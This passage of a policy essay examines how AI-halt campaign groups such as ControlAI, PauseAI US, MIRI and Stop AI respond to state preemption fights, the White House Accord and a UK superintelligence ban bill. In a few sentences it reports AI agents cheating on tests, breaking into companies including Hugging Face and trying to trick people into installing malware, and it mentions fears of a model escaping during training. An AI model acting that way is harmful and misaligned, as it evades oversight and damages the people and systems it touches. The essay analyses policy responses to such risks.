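After Congress declined to put a moratorium in the annual defence bill later that year, President Trump tried to restrain the states through Executive Order 14365. The order, which he signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

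An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and agencies were slow to carry this one out. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. But the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation by June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). This delayed the Federal Communications Commission, which was supposed to wait for the evaluation before considering a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones.

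The pressure may still have had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court ruled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already overrode laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputed the commission's authority to do this.

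The White House also asked Congress for a law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), its framework of 20 March would let states keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". A group that fears a model might escape during training would have little use for the powers that states would keep. The Future of Life Institute opposed the framework. In its *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*, Michael Kleinman accused large technology companies and their allies in the administration of being desperate to stop states from regulating AI.

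In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, hire licensed auditors every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years.

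Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

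The change in wording could matter a great deal to a group that wants a halt. A state law forbidding training above some limit would regulate how developers build AI, so the June draft would probably have blocked it. Such a law is not obviously about transparency, audits or incident reports, so the revised bill might have left it in force. But a future version of SB 53 with stronger audits would have conflicted with the FRONTIER Act. Supporters of transparency laws and supporters of a halt could therefore disagree about how bad the same preemption clause was.

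Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, still objected to the bill's three-year limit on states, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Congress had not yet passed any law overriding state AI laws.

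It is hard to find any position from PauseAI US on the FRONTIER Act. In 2025 the group objected that Congress would stop the states from regulating AI and offer nothing in exchange, but that objection would not apply to a bill with mandatory audits. Elmore and De Simone did not say how strong a federal law would have to be before they would accept preemption.

### Why a group might defend the power and neglect the laws

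A group that expects little from SB 53 can still care whether California can pass a stronger law. Many of the leading AI companies are based there, and legislators might be willing to limit training after a frightening accident. The moratorium would have blocked such limits until 2035, which is too late for states to help if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, as some people expect.

Fighting the moratorium also took much less effort than working on the laws themselves. The moratorium was one provision in one bill, and volunteers could help by making a five-minute phone call. The technology lobby group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Improving even a few of these bills takes lawyers and months of negotiating definitions.

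Groups that oppose preemption are also less likely to suggest that published frameworks are enough, just as ControlAI could fight the EU exemption in 2023 without endorsing the rest of the AI Act.

The drawback is that if every state stops at a law like SB 53, the groups will have protected states' power to pass stronger laws without any state using it. State laws also serve as drafts for federal ones. Obernolte and Trahan's June proposal used SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, its definition of catastrophe as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and its term "frontier AI framework". An organisation that stayed out of the 2025 negotiations in Sacramento therefore gave up a chance to influence the text that Congress was considering a year later.

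States' power to regulate AI may be a secondary issue for MIRI, because the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues depends on the American and Chinese governments. California cannot join a treaty, and a federal ban on state AI laws would not stop the president from negotiating one. A national halt would also have to override any state that wanted to let AI training continue. This could explain why it is hard to find a MIRI statement on preemption, but it doesn't show that MIRI was indifferent. Stop AI's proposal also relies on national governments, starting with the United States.

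A statement by ControlAI on preemption is equally hard to find, but in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* the group told the administration that superintelligence would threaten the survival of the United States no matter who built it. It also compared AGI to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that the administration's eventual plan began by promising the industry freedom from "bureaucratic red tape". ControlAI put much of its effort into national legislatures in other countries. In its report on 2025, it claims that its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, also testified.

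### The White House Accord

On 3 September 2026, legislators who wrote SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 went beyond asking for transparency and urged AI companies to slow down. Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They also wrote a letter proposing that the companies negotiate an agreement among themselves and let outsiders verify it. They stressed that this would not replace government action.

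On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that unintentionally break into other systems.

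The accord is voluntary, and its wording is weak even for a voluntary document. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the only firm promise, the only one using the word "will", is to meet regularly and set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law. It does not mention slowing development, although Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier that month and Sam Altman had agreed.

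Critics compared the accord with the voluntary commitments that many of the same companies made to President Biden in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that his colleagues knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. Marcus made the legitimation argument in a paraphrase quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, saying that the companies had agreed "not to be regulated" and were asking the public to trust them.

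A response to the accord from PauseAI US or ControlAI is hard to find, and MIRI's and Stop AI's responses are also unclear. In their 2023 paper for ControlAI, Miotti and his colleague Akash Wasil called voluntary commitments "inappropriate and insufficient." Nothing in the accord obviously resolves that objection, though they were writing about earlier promises and the accord did add a call for outside auditors.

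Organisations nearer the middle have left a clearer record. In June, the Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed an earlier executive order setting up an AI working group as "an important step in the right direction", but added that voluntary frameworks were not enough (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). In October, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the accord's title was Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

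The accord came with an order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which could cause trouble for groups that want to ban superintelligence. If the term comes to include chatbots and ordinary business software, a demand to ban superintelligence will sound far broader than these groups intend, and they will have to explain what they mean each time.

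Campaigners may also find the accord harder to use against companies than the promises they made in Seoul. PauseAI could accuse Google of breaking its promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a company that says only that it believes it should have good controls can be telling the truth even if its controls turn out to be poor.

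## ControlAI's campaign for binding limits in the British Parliament

In Sacramento, Brussels and Washington, the groups responded to measures that other people had written, but Britain had no frontier AI bill. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models with binding rules, but the government never introduced them. ControlAI instead wrote its own demands and took them to politicians one at a time.

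### Three phases

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) divides its demands into three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws that ControlAI wants countries to pass immediately. It expects these laws, if governments implement them properly, to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that the controls survive secret projects and rivalry between states. People would turn to the benefits of much more powerful AI only in Phase 2, Flourishing. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, described the proposal as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and then flourish in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

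ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists policies that a single country could adopt immediately. These policies would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with dangerous capabilities such as hacking and precursors such as automated AI research. Before running an AI system, a company would have to show that the system would not use any forbidden capability. Developers of advanced AI would also need a licence.

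Developers would need a license for the advanced AI that the bans left legal, whereas SB 53 only requires them to publish their plans. The demonstration required before running a system resembles SB 1047's "reasonable assurance". Both depend on tests that may miss what a model can do.

ControlAI wants to start with a domestic prohibition and hopes that enough countries will copy it to make a treaty possible, whereas MIRI's staged route to a treaty leaves the prohibition until late.

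### One politician at a time

ControlAI launched its Direct Institutional Plan in 2025. Campaigners first write policies aimed at superintelligence and its precursors. They then explain the danger to everyone involved in the democratic process, including legislators, officials and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. Anyone can carry out the plan without joining ControlAI.

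The briefings are openly about human extinction. ControlAI attributes its early results to "clear, honest, direct engagement" and says it used no complicated political manoeuvring. The sponsors of SB 1047 were more guarded in their letters to the California committee.

ControlAI began briefing British politicians in late 2024. In less than three months, more than 20 politicians supported its campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) put the number at more than 100 on 9 December 2025. The fullest count is in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff, and they declare this conflict of interest.

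According to that post, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, and the organisation had held more than 160 meetings. Of the 125, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 7 per cent of the 650 members of the Commons had therefore signed. The totals come from ControlAI, but it publishes the names, so a politician listed by mistake could object.

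About three staff did this work, and roughly 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met with them and were not already supporters signed afterwards. The rate is impressive for a small group with no contacts in Parliament. The briefings would probably persuade a smaller share of Parliament as a whole, because politicians who agree to discuss extinction are likely to be more open to the argument than those who ignore the email.

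lgonza ranks the campaign among the fastest of its kind in recent British politics. One of the comparisons also shows how far it has to go. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion on climate change, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signing a motion commits an MP to very little, as lgonza points out, but the Big Ask had roughly nine times as many MPs.

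### What they signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It praises specialised AI for boosting growth, innovation and public services, but warns that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It concludes that Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

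The signatories therefore endorsed binding regulation but not a prohibition. They did not themselves say that AI might cause extinction, only that prominent people had said so. A law like SB 1047 would have met the statement's demand, and something weaker might have too. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI when the government recommended the scaling policies that ControlAI attacked in 2023.

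Press reports generally distinguished the call for regulation from the call to prohibit superintelligence. TechRepublic described a call for tougher regulation, and California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quoted the statement separately from Miotti's own view that countries should prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI could have asked for more, as it did in the German version of its *Campaign Statement*, which calls for an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". That version names Canada as the country that should negotiate the regime, presumably a leftover from a Canadian version.

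A politician can thus sign the British statement without accepting a halt. The government could then pass a modest law, claim to have kept its promise, and leave the signatories with no grounds for complaint. Published versions of this objection are hard to find, but Miotti's own argument supports it. He wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article for the radio station LBC, that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that only a worldwide prohibition would reduce it. If he is right, signatories who want regulation short of a ban are asking for a law that would leave the danger in place.

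A direct reply from ControlAI is also hard to find. The nearest thing is its argument that the main obstacle to winning support is lack of awareness, and that each public supporter makes the next one easier to win. In Canada, Germany and the United States, its staff could begin by telling legislators that dozens of their British counterparts already recognised the risk. On this theory, the statement is meant to get politicians talking publicly about superintelligence, and stronger demands can follow. ControlAI was open about those demands, since the page that carries the statement also offers politicians a draft bill.

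### From speeches to a bill

Three of the signatories on ControlAI's list soon spoke about AI in Parliament. Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate on the risks of AI on 8 January 2026. According to *AI Systems* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record, Baroness Cass agreed with almost everything he said but feared that his estimate of a five-year window was optimistic. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard (2026) records him thanking ControlAI for its support.

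Alex Sobel, a Labour MP also on the list, tried to put the demands into law. On 18 March 2026, with ControlAI's help, he and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also have required the government to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could have introduced the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere.

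The amendment was a partial measure because it covered only facilities in Britain and would have let companies keep training more powerful models until an emergency began. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government later rejected the idea, and adds that a kill switch could work only with international agreement.

Sobel next proposed a ban on pursuing superintelligence. He had already argued for one in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) as a way to keep the manifesto promise of an AI bill, which could make the pursuit illegal and put AISI in charge of enforcement. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains.

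ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on the system's intelligence or training computation. Anyone who intentionally worked on such a system, or recklessly risked creating one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Complying with a voluntary code, such as a company's scaling policy, would be no defence to a charge of intentional development.

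The draft also restricts three kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | Examples in the draft | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without real human control | Developers take prescribed precautions against material improvements |
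| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Intentional work on it is a crime |

The rule on skills could cover much more than work on superintelligence. General-purpose models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, and under the draft any material improvement in hacking would create a presumption that the developer had run a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence. A prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable person would not have gone ahead. The home secretary would write the detailed precautions, and depending on how strict they were, the law might stop most frontier development in Britain or barely slow it.

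The draft leaves out the licensing system that ControlAI had recommended in 2025 and sets no date or condition for ending the ban. It does not apply to work done wholly abroad, so OpenAI could train a forbidden model in the United States without breaking British law. For this reason it would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year. Miotti calls Sobel's bill the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*

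On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) names several of them, including Robin Butler, John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, who also appear on ControlAI's earlier list.

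This is the best evidence for ControlAI's theory, because at least some people who had signed a request for regulation later signed a request for a ban. But fewer people signed the letter than the 93 Westminster supporters ControlAI had claimed in May. Some of the supporters who didn't sign may have been unwilling to go that far, or may not have seen the letter.

### The government's position

Ministers have taken superintelligence seriously but have not accepted ControlAI's call for binding limits. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, wrote in December 2025 that there was much uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" and to AISI's work (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*,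 2026).

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government said that a ban was not the "right approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was still exploring narrower measures on risks to national security. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but reports of what happened that day are hard to find. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, since Parliament sets aside little time for them.

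The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members sit in both houses, called in September for an AI bill and a single regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complains that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. It wanted heavier duties for riskier systems and a right to challenge decisions made with AI. Such a bill would be a partial measure, but much wider in scope than the "surgical" bill ControlAI prefers. Sobel chairs the committee, so its report and his bill are not entirely independent evidence of parliamentary opinion.

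Burnham went further than his ministers had on 30 November. He told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point and might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response: a new cabinet committee on AI and a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree in 2027. The compact's four guardrails would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but announced no frontier AI bill or ban. ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to work intentionally on automated AI research, whereas Burnham described much the same activity as dangerous and asked the companies to be transparent about it.

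### Credit

Some of this would have happened without ControlAI. Labour promised binding regulation before the briefings began. Other campaigners, including PauseAI UK, were trying to persuade the same politicians. Des Browne, one of ControlAI's supporters, also signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind. Sobel had signed the international call to prohibit superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute promoted before he wrote his LabourList article.

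Events in 2026 probably did more than any briefing to change the mood. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, and AISI's tests went wrong. Burnham attributed his warning to AISI and to conversations with the heads of AI companies. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he also linked a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to AI tools. His promise to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda partly matches the September letter, and ControlAI says it has briefed the Prime Minister's office. No public evidence shows that the letter or the briefing influenced him, and a compact on guardrails falls far short of the ban the letter requested.

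ControlAI can reasonably claim credit for the draft bill, a large part in the amendment, some help with the Lords debates, and getting a list of politicians to speak about superintelligence who might otherwise have said nothing. It has had much less access to the people who decide what becomes law. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Most of the politicians it has persuaded are backbenchers and peers, who can introduce a bill but cannot make the government find time for it.

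## Whether a partial law brings a halt closer

ControlAI asked British politicians to support regulation first and a ban later. That order makes sense only if politicians who agree to the first request become more likely to agree to the second. PauseAI US acted on a similar assumption with SB 1047, while Yudkowsky acted on the opposite one when he declined to sign the 2023 letter. Nobody can test both approaches under the same political conditions, but evidence can support or weaken each side's claims.

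### Rules that protect the race

Connor Leahy attacked scaling policies before the Bletchley summit. A year later he, Alfour, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and two others extended the criticism to much of AI governance in *The Compendium*. It says that many safety and governance efforts "have been co-opted by the very actors racing to AGI", and accuses the companies in the race of undermining regulation, cutting corners on safety and stoking conflict between states to justify it.

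They object in particular to what they call the reactive framework, in which developers keep scaling until a test reveals a danger. In most hazardous industries, a company has to put safeguards in place before anything goes wrong, and the reactive framework reverses that burden of proof. It also relies on people recognising a dangerous result. Leahy and his co-authors complain that whenever AI reaches a milestone, somebody explains that the milestone was never important. The complaint is a little unfair to scaling policies, which set their thresholds before any model reaches them, but a company can still argue about whether its model has crossed one.

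One of the five authors, replying to readers online, asked about scaling policies, "what is the full plan?" A policy may set out how evaluators can detect a dangerous model. But almost everything that has to happen afterwards would need measures as strong as those in ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, and by then companies would have spent years building more powerful systems. On this view, a test-based rule postpones the hard political decision and makes the delay look responsible.

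Stop AI distrusts safety rules for a simpler reason. Its proposal calls AI safety "an illusion" because no experiment could prove that an AGI will stay safe. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, written by an organiser, gives a longer argument and puts the eventual risk above 99 per cent. It argues that an AGI would consist of a vast number of hardware and software parts. Parts that helped to keep themselves running and get themselves copied would become more common over time, whatever goals the designers had chosen for the whole system. Machines can use temperatures and chemicals that kill people, so in the long run this selection would make the planet uninhabitable. The piece also argues that no control system could catch and correct every such change.

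Commenters were not convinced. One pointed out that errors in automated chip factories do not build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice and fix them. Another wanted Stop AI to drop the 99 per cent figure, since even its natural allies in PauseAI would have to distance themselves from it. The more modest claim in Stop AI's proposal is easier to defend and is enough for a precautionary case against building an AGI.

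If Stop AI is right, legislators who require safety tests are promising the public something no test can deliver. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Scientific American, also argues that efforts such as the Bletchley Declaration and OpenAI's Superalignment programme will not make AGI safe, because the problem of controlling it has no solution.

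Some supporters of partial laws have made statements that fit this suspicion. When SB 53 passed the legislature, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, called it "a triumph for transparency and trust" in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. He welcomed the bill on the grounds that America could win the AI race only if Americans knew that AI was safe. According to the legitimation argument, people will use a modest law in this way.

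Still, a law that fails to make AI safe would prevent a halt only if voters believed it had dealt with the problem, or if politicians used it as an excuse to do nothing more. Newsom, who could have claimed that SB 53 was enough, said that it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The people who make the legitimation argument don't apply it to every law, either. The *Compendium* author who questioned scaling policies also gave "huge props" to the Center for AI Safety for SB 1047 and any bills that might follow it, though only in a personal capacity. Stop AI's proposal includes bans on deepfakes, on AI in mass surveillance and on biased AI systems in fields such as insurance. These bans would not stop AGI, but Stop AI does not seem to fear that they would reassure anyone. Those who make the argument worry most when governments adopt the companies' own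 approach to safety.

### Small steps and the people who take them

A group can think a partial law harmless and still consider it a waste of effort. The same *Compendium* author proposed testing any plan by asking whether people would be safe from superintelligence if governments implemented it perfectly. SB 53 fails this test because, even if every developer fully obeyed it, they would publish their frameworks, report their incidents and continue training.

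Even SB 1047's most prominent scientific supporters thought its requirements were modest. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) quotes Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calling it "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks. They were defending the bill against the charge of overregulation, but to somebody who expects extinction by default, the description sounds more like an admission that the bill would not have worked.

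However, the test is too strict for a single law. MIRI's staged route to a treaty begins with chip tracking and information sharing, and it would also fail if people judged it only by that first stage. The *Compendium* suggests identifying what any good plan would need and working on that. By this standard, SB 1047's record-keeping rule for computing providers was valuable, because a halt would depend on similar records. A published safety framework is less obviously useful, although officials might learn something about the companies from it.

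Supporters of partial laws have described several ways a weak law could lead to a stronger one. Elmore and De Simone hoped that other states would copy California. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said in Wiener's press release that SB 53 would help provide the evidence for informed policy decisions. Even if a bill fails, the campaign for it can recruit people whom campaigners can ask for help again. More than 4,000 supporters called Newsom's office in September 2024 to ask him to sign SB 1047, and more than 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*.

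One reply is that bargaining weakens a bill long before it can serve as a step towards anything. Wiener told KQED in the summer of 2024 that he was not interested in "a symbolic bill" and would not agree to amendments that made SB 1047 weak. By mid-August the bill had lost its new regulator and most of the penalties that could apply before a disaster. Wiener may well have thought the remaining bill was still strong, but Eleveld argued in *California SB 1047* that the technology lobby, though it had not fully defeated the bill, had weakened it so much that it might have no real effect on AI safety. Eleveld co-founded the Transparency Coalition, which was backing a different California bill, on training data.

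A group that openly wants a halt also makes it easy for opponents to describe a reporting law as the first move towards shutting the industry down, as some did with SB 1047. The law's supporters then have to defend a halt to win a reporting requirement. Hiding the aim would be dishonest and probably wouldn't work for long. But when the aim is open, the more a law would do to bring a halt closer, the more reason opponents have to fight it as hard as they would fight a halt.

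### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. The numbers below are only an illustration, and none of the groups has proposed them. Let *h* be the chance of a halt, *a* the chance that humanity survives if there is a halt, and *b* the chance that it survives if there isn't. The overall chance of survival, *S*, is then

S = h·a + (1 − h)·b

In a hypothetical case, a pessimist thinks that *a* is 0.60 and *b* is 0.05, and an optimist thinks that *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.90. Both put the chance of a halt at 0.10. A legislature then passes a partial law that makes continued development slightly safer, which raises *b* by 0.01 for both of them. The law may also change the chance of a halt.

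| | Chance of a halt | Survival, according to the pessimist | Survival, according to the optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.908 |
| Law makes a halt more likely | 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.918 |
| Law makes a halt less likely | 0.08 | 0.103 | 0.916 |
| Law rules out a halt | 0 | 0.060 | 0.910 |

The optimist should support the law in every row. The pessimist should support it if it makes a halt more likely and oppose it if the chance of a halt falls to 0.08, even though the law makes development safer by the same amount in both cases.

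The point at which a law starts to do harm follows from the formula. If the law raises *b* to *b′* and lowers the chance of a halt by *d*, survival stays the same when

d = (1 − h)(b′ − b) / (a − b′)

For the pessimist this gives 0.009 / 0.54, or about 0.017, so the law does harm if it lowers the chance of a halt from 0.10 to below about 0.083. For the optimist it gives 0.009 / 0.07, or about 0.13. This is more than the original 0.10, so on the optimist's estimates the law helps even if it makes a halt impossible.

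Somebody who believes that no known safety method works may doubt that a transparency law could raise *b* by 0.01. If it raises *b* by only 0.001, the law does harm on balance once the chance of a halt falls from 0.10 to about 0.098. The insufficiency argument is therefore not a reason by itself to oppose a law, but if it is right, the law has very little benefit to offset any political damage. For someone who accepts the argument, the law's value depends almost entirely on whether it makes a halt more or less likely.

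The model leaves some things out. A law might also change *a*, because good records of who owns AI chips would make a halt easier to enforce. Raising *a* from 0.60 to 0.70 would add 0.01 to the pessimist's chance of survival. A law that slowed development would give governments more time to agree on a halt, which would raise *h*. Nobody can estimate the chance of a halt to the nearest percentage point, so the best anyone can do is look for evidence on whether partial measures usually help or hinder stronger ones.

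### Evidence from climate policy

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested a version of the legitimation argument on climate policy in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. People were less likely to support a carbon tax when a milder measure was also on offer, a nudge that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope that they could deal with the problem without paying much.

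The effect went away when the experimenters played down the cost of the tax and told people how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge did not fall. If AI policy works the same way, a group could back a partial law without harming the case for a halt, as long as it says clearly how little the law does. PauseAI did roughly this in Brussels when it praised the AI Act and said that the Act did not address existential risk. ControlAI's British statement is riskier because it contains no such warning.

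The comparison with AI is loose. Participants in an experiment consider hypothetical policies for a few minutes, while a political campaign lasts for years and has opponents. A carbon tax also costs voters money directly, so a cheaper alternative appeals to them, whereas the costs of a halt would fall first on AI companies and their investors. A weaker alternative to a halt may therefore most tempt politicians who want to avoid a fight with the industry. Only one of the six experiments involved people close to policymaking.

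Experiments that test the same question about AI are hard to find. Researchers could tell half of a sample about SB 53 and then ask everyone whether they would support a ban on superintelligence. Existing polls measure only the general level of support. Stop AI's proposal cites 2023 surveys by the AI Policy Institute, a polling organisation, in which 72 per cent of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63 per cent wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. Stop AI's own organiser warned against reading too much into the second figure, because answering a poll commits people to very little.

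*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments on how a movement's radicals affect its moderates. The experiments involved 2,772 people, and one was about animal rights and the other about climate change. A moderate group gained support when another group in the same movement used tactics such as violence or destroying property. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

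Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Just Stop Oil demanded an end to new oil and gas projects. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that month could explain part of the change.

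Stop AI cites Just Stop Oil as a model. In its proposal, it credits Just Stop Oil with stopping new British oil and gas licences with the active support of far less than 1 per cent of the population, but Labour had promised this policy in its manifesto and many other people had argued for it. Ostarek's result gives some support to the idea that disruption can help a cause, but the organisation it helped was Friends of the Earth. The equivalent in AI politics would be a group such as Encode, which wants audits and incident reports.

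These studies suggest that groups demanding a halt might make partial laws easier to pass, which is the reverse of the stepping-stone argument that partial laws make a halt easier to pass. They also give MIRI little reason to expect that its own campaign will help partial laws pass. Simpson and his colleagues found that a radical agenda was not enough, and MIRI pursues its radical agenda through books, interviews and meetings. Stop AI's blockades are more radical, but they are still much milder than the property destruction and violence in the experiments.

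### The partial test ban

Partial limits on nuclear weapons have a longer record than partial AI laws. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Much of the protest movement had wanted to end all testing. In the treaty's preamble, the three governments said they still sought to end all tests permanently.

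The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went on testing nuclear weapons underground for decades after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The United States carried out roughly two thirds of its thousand or so tests after that. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

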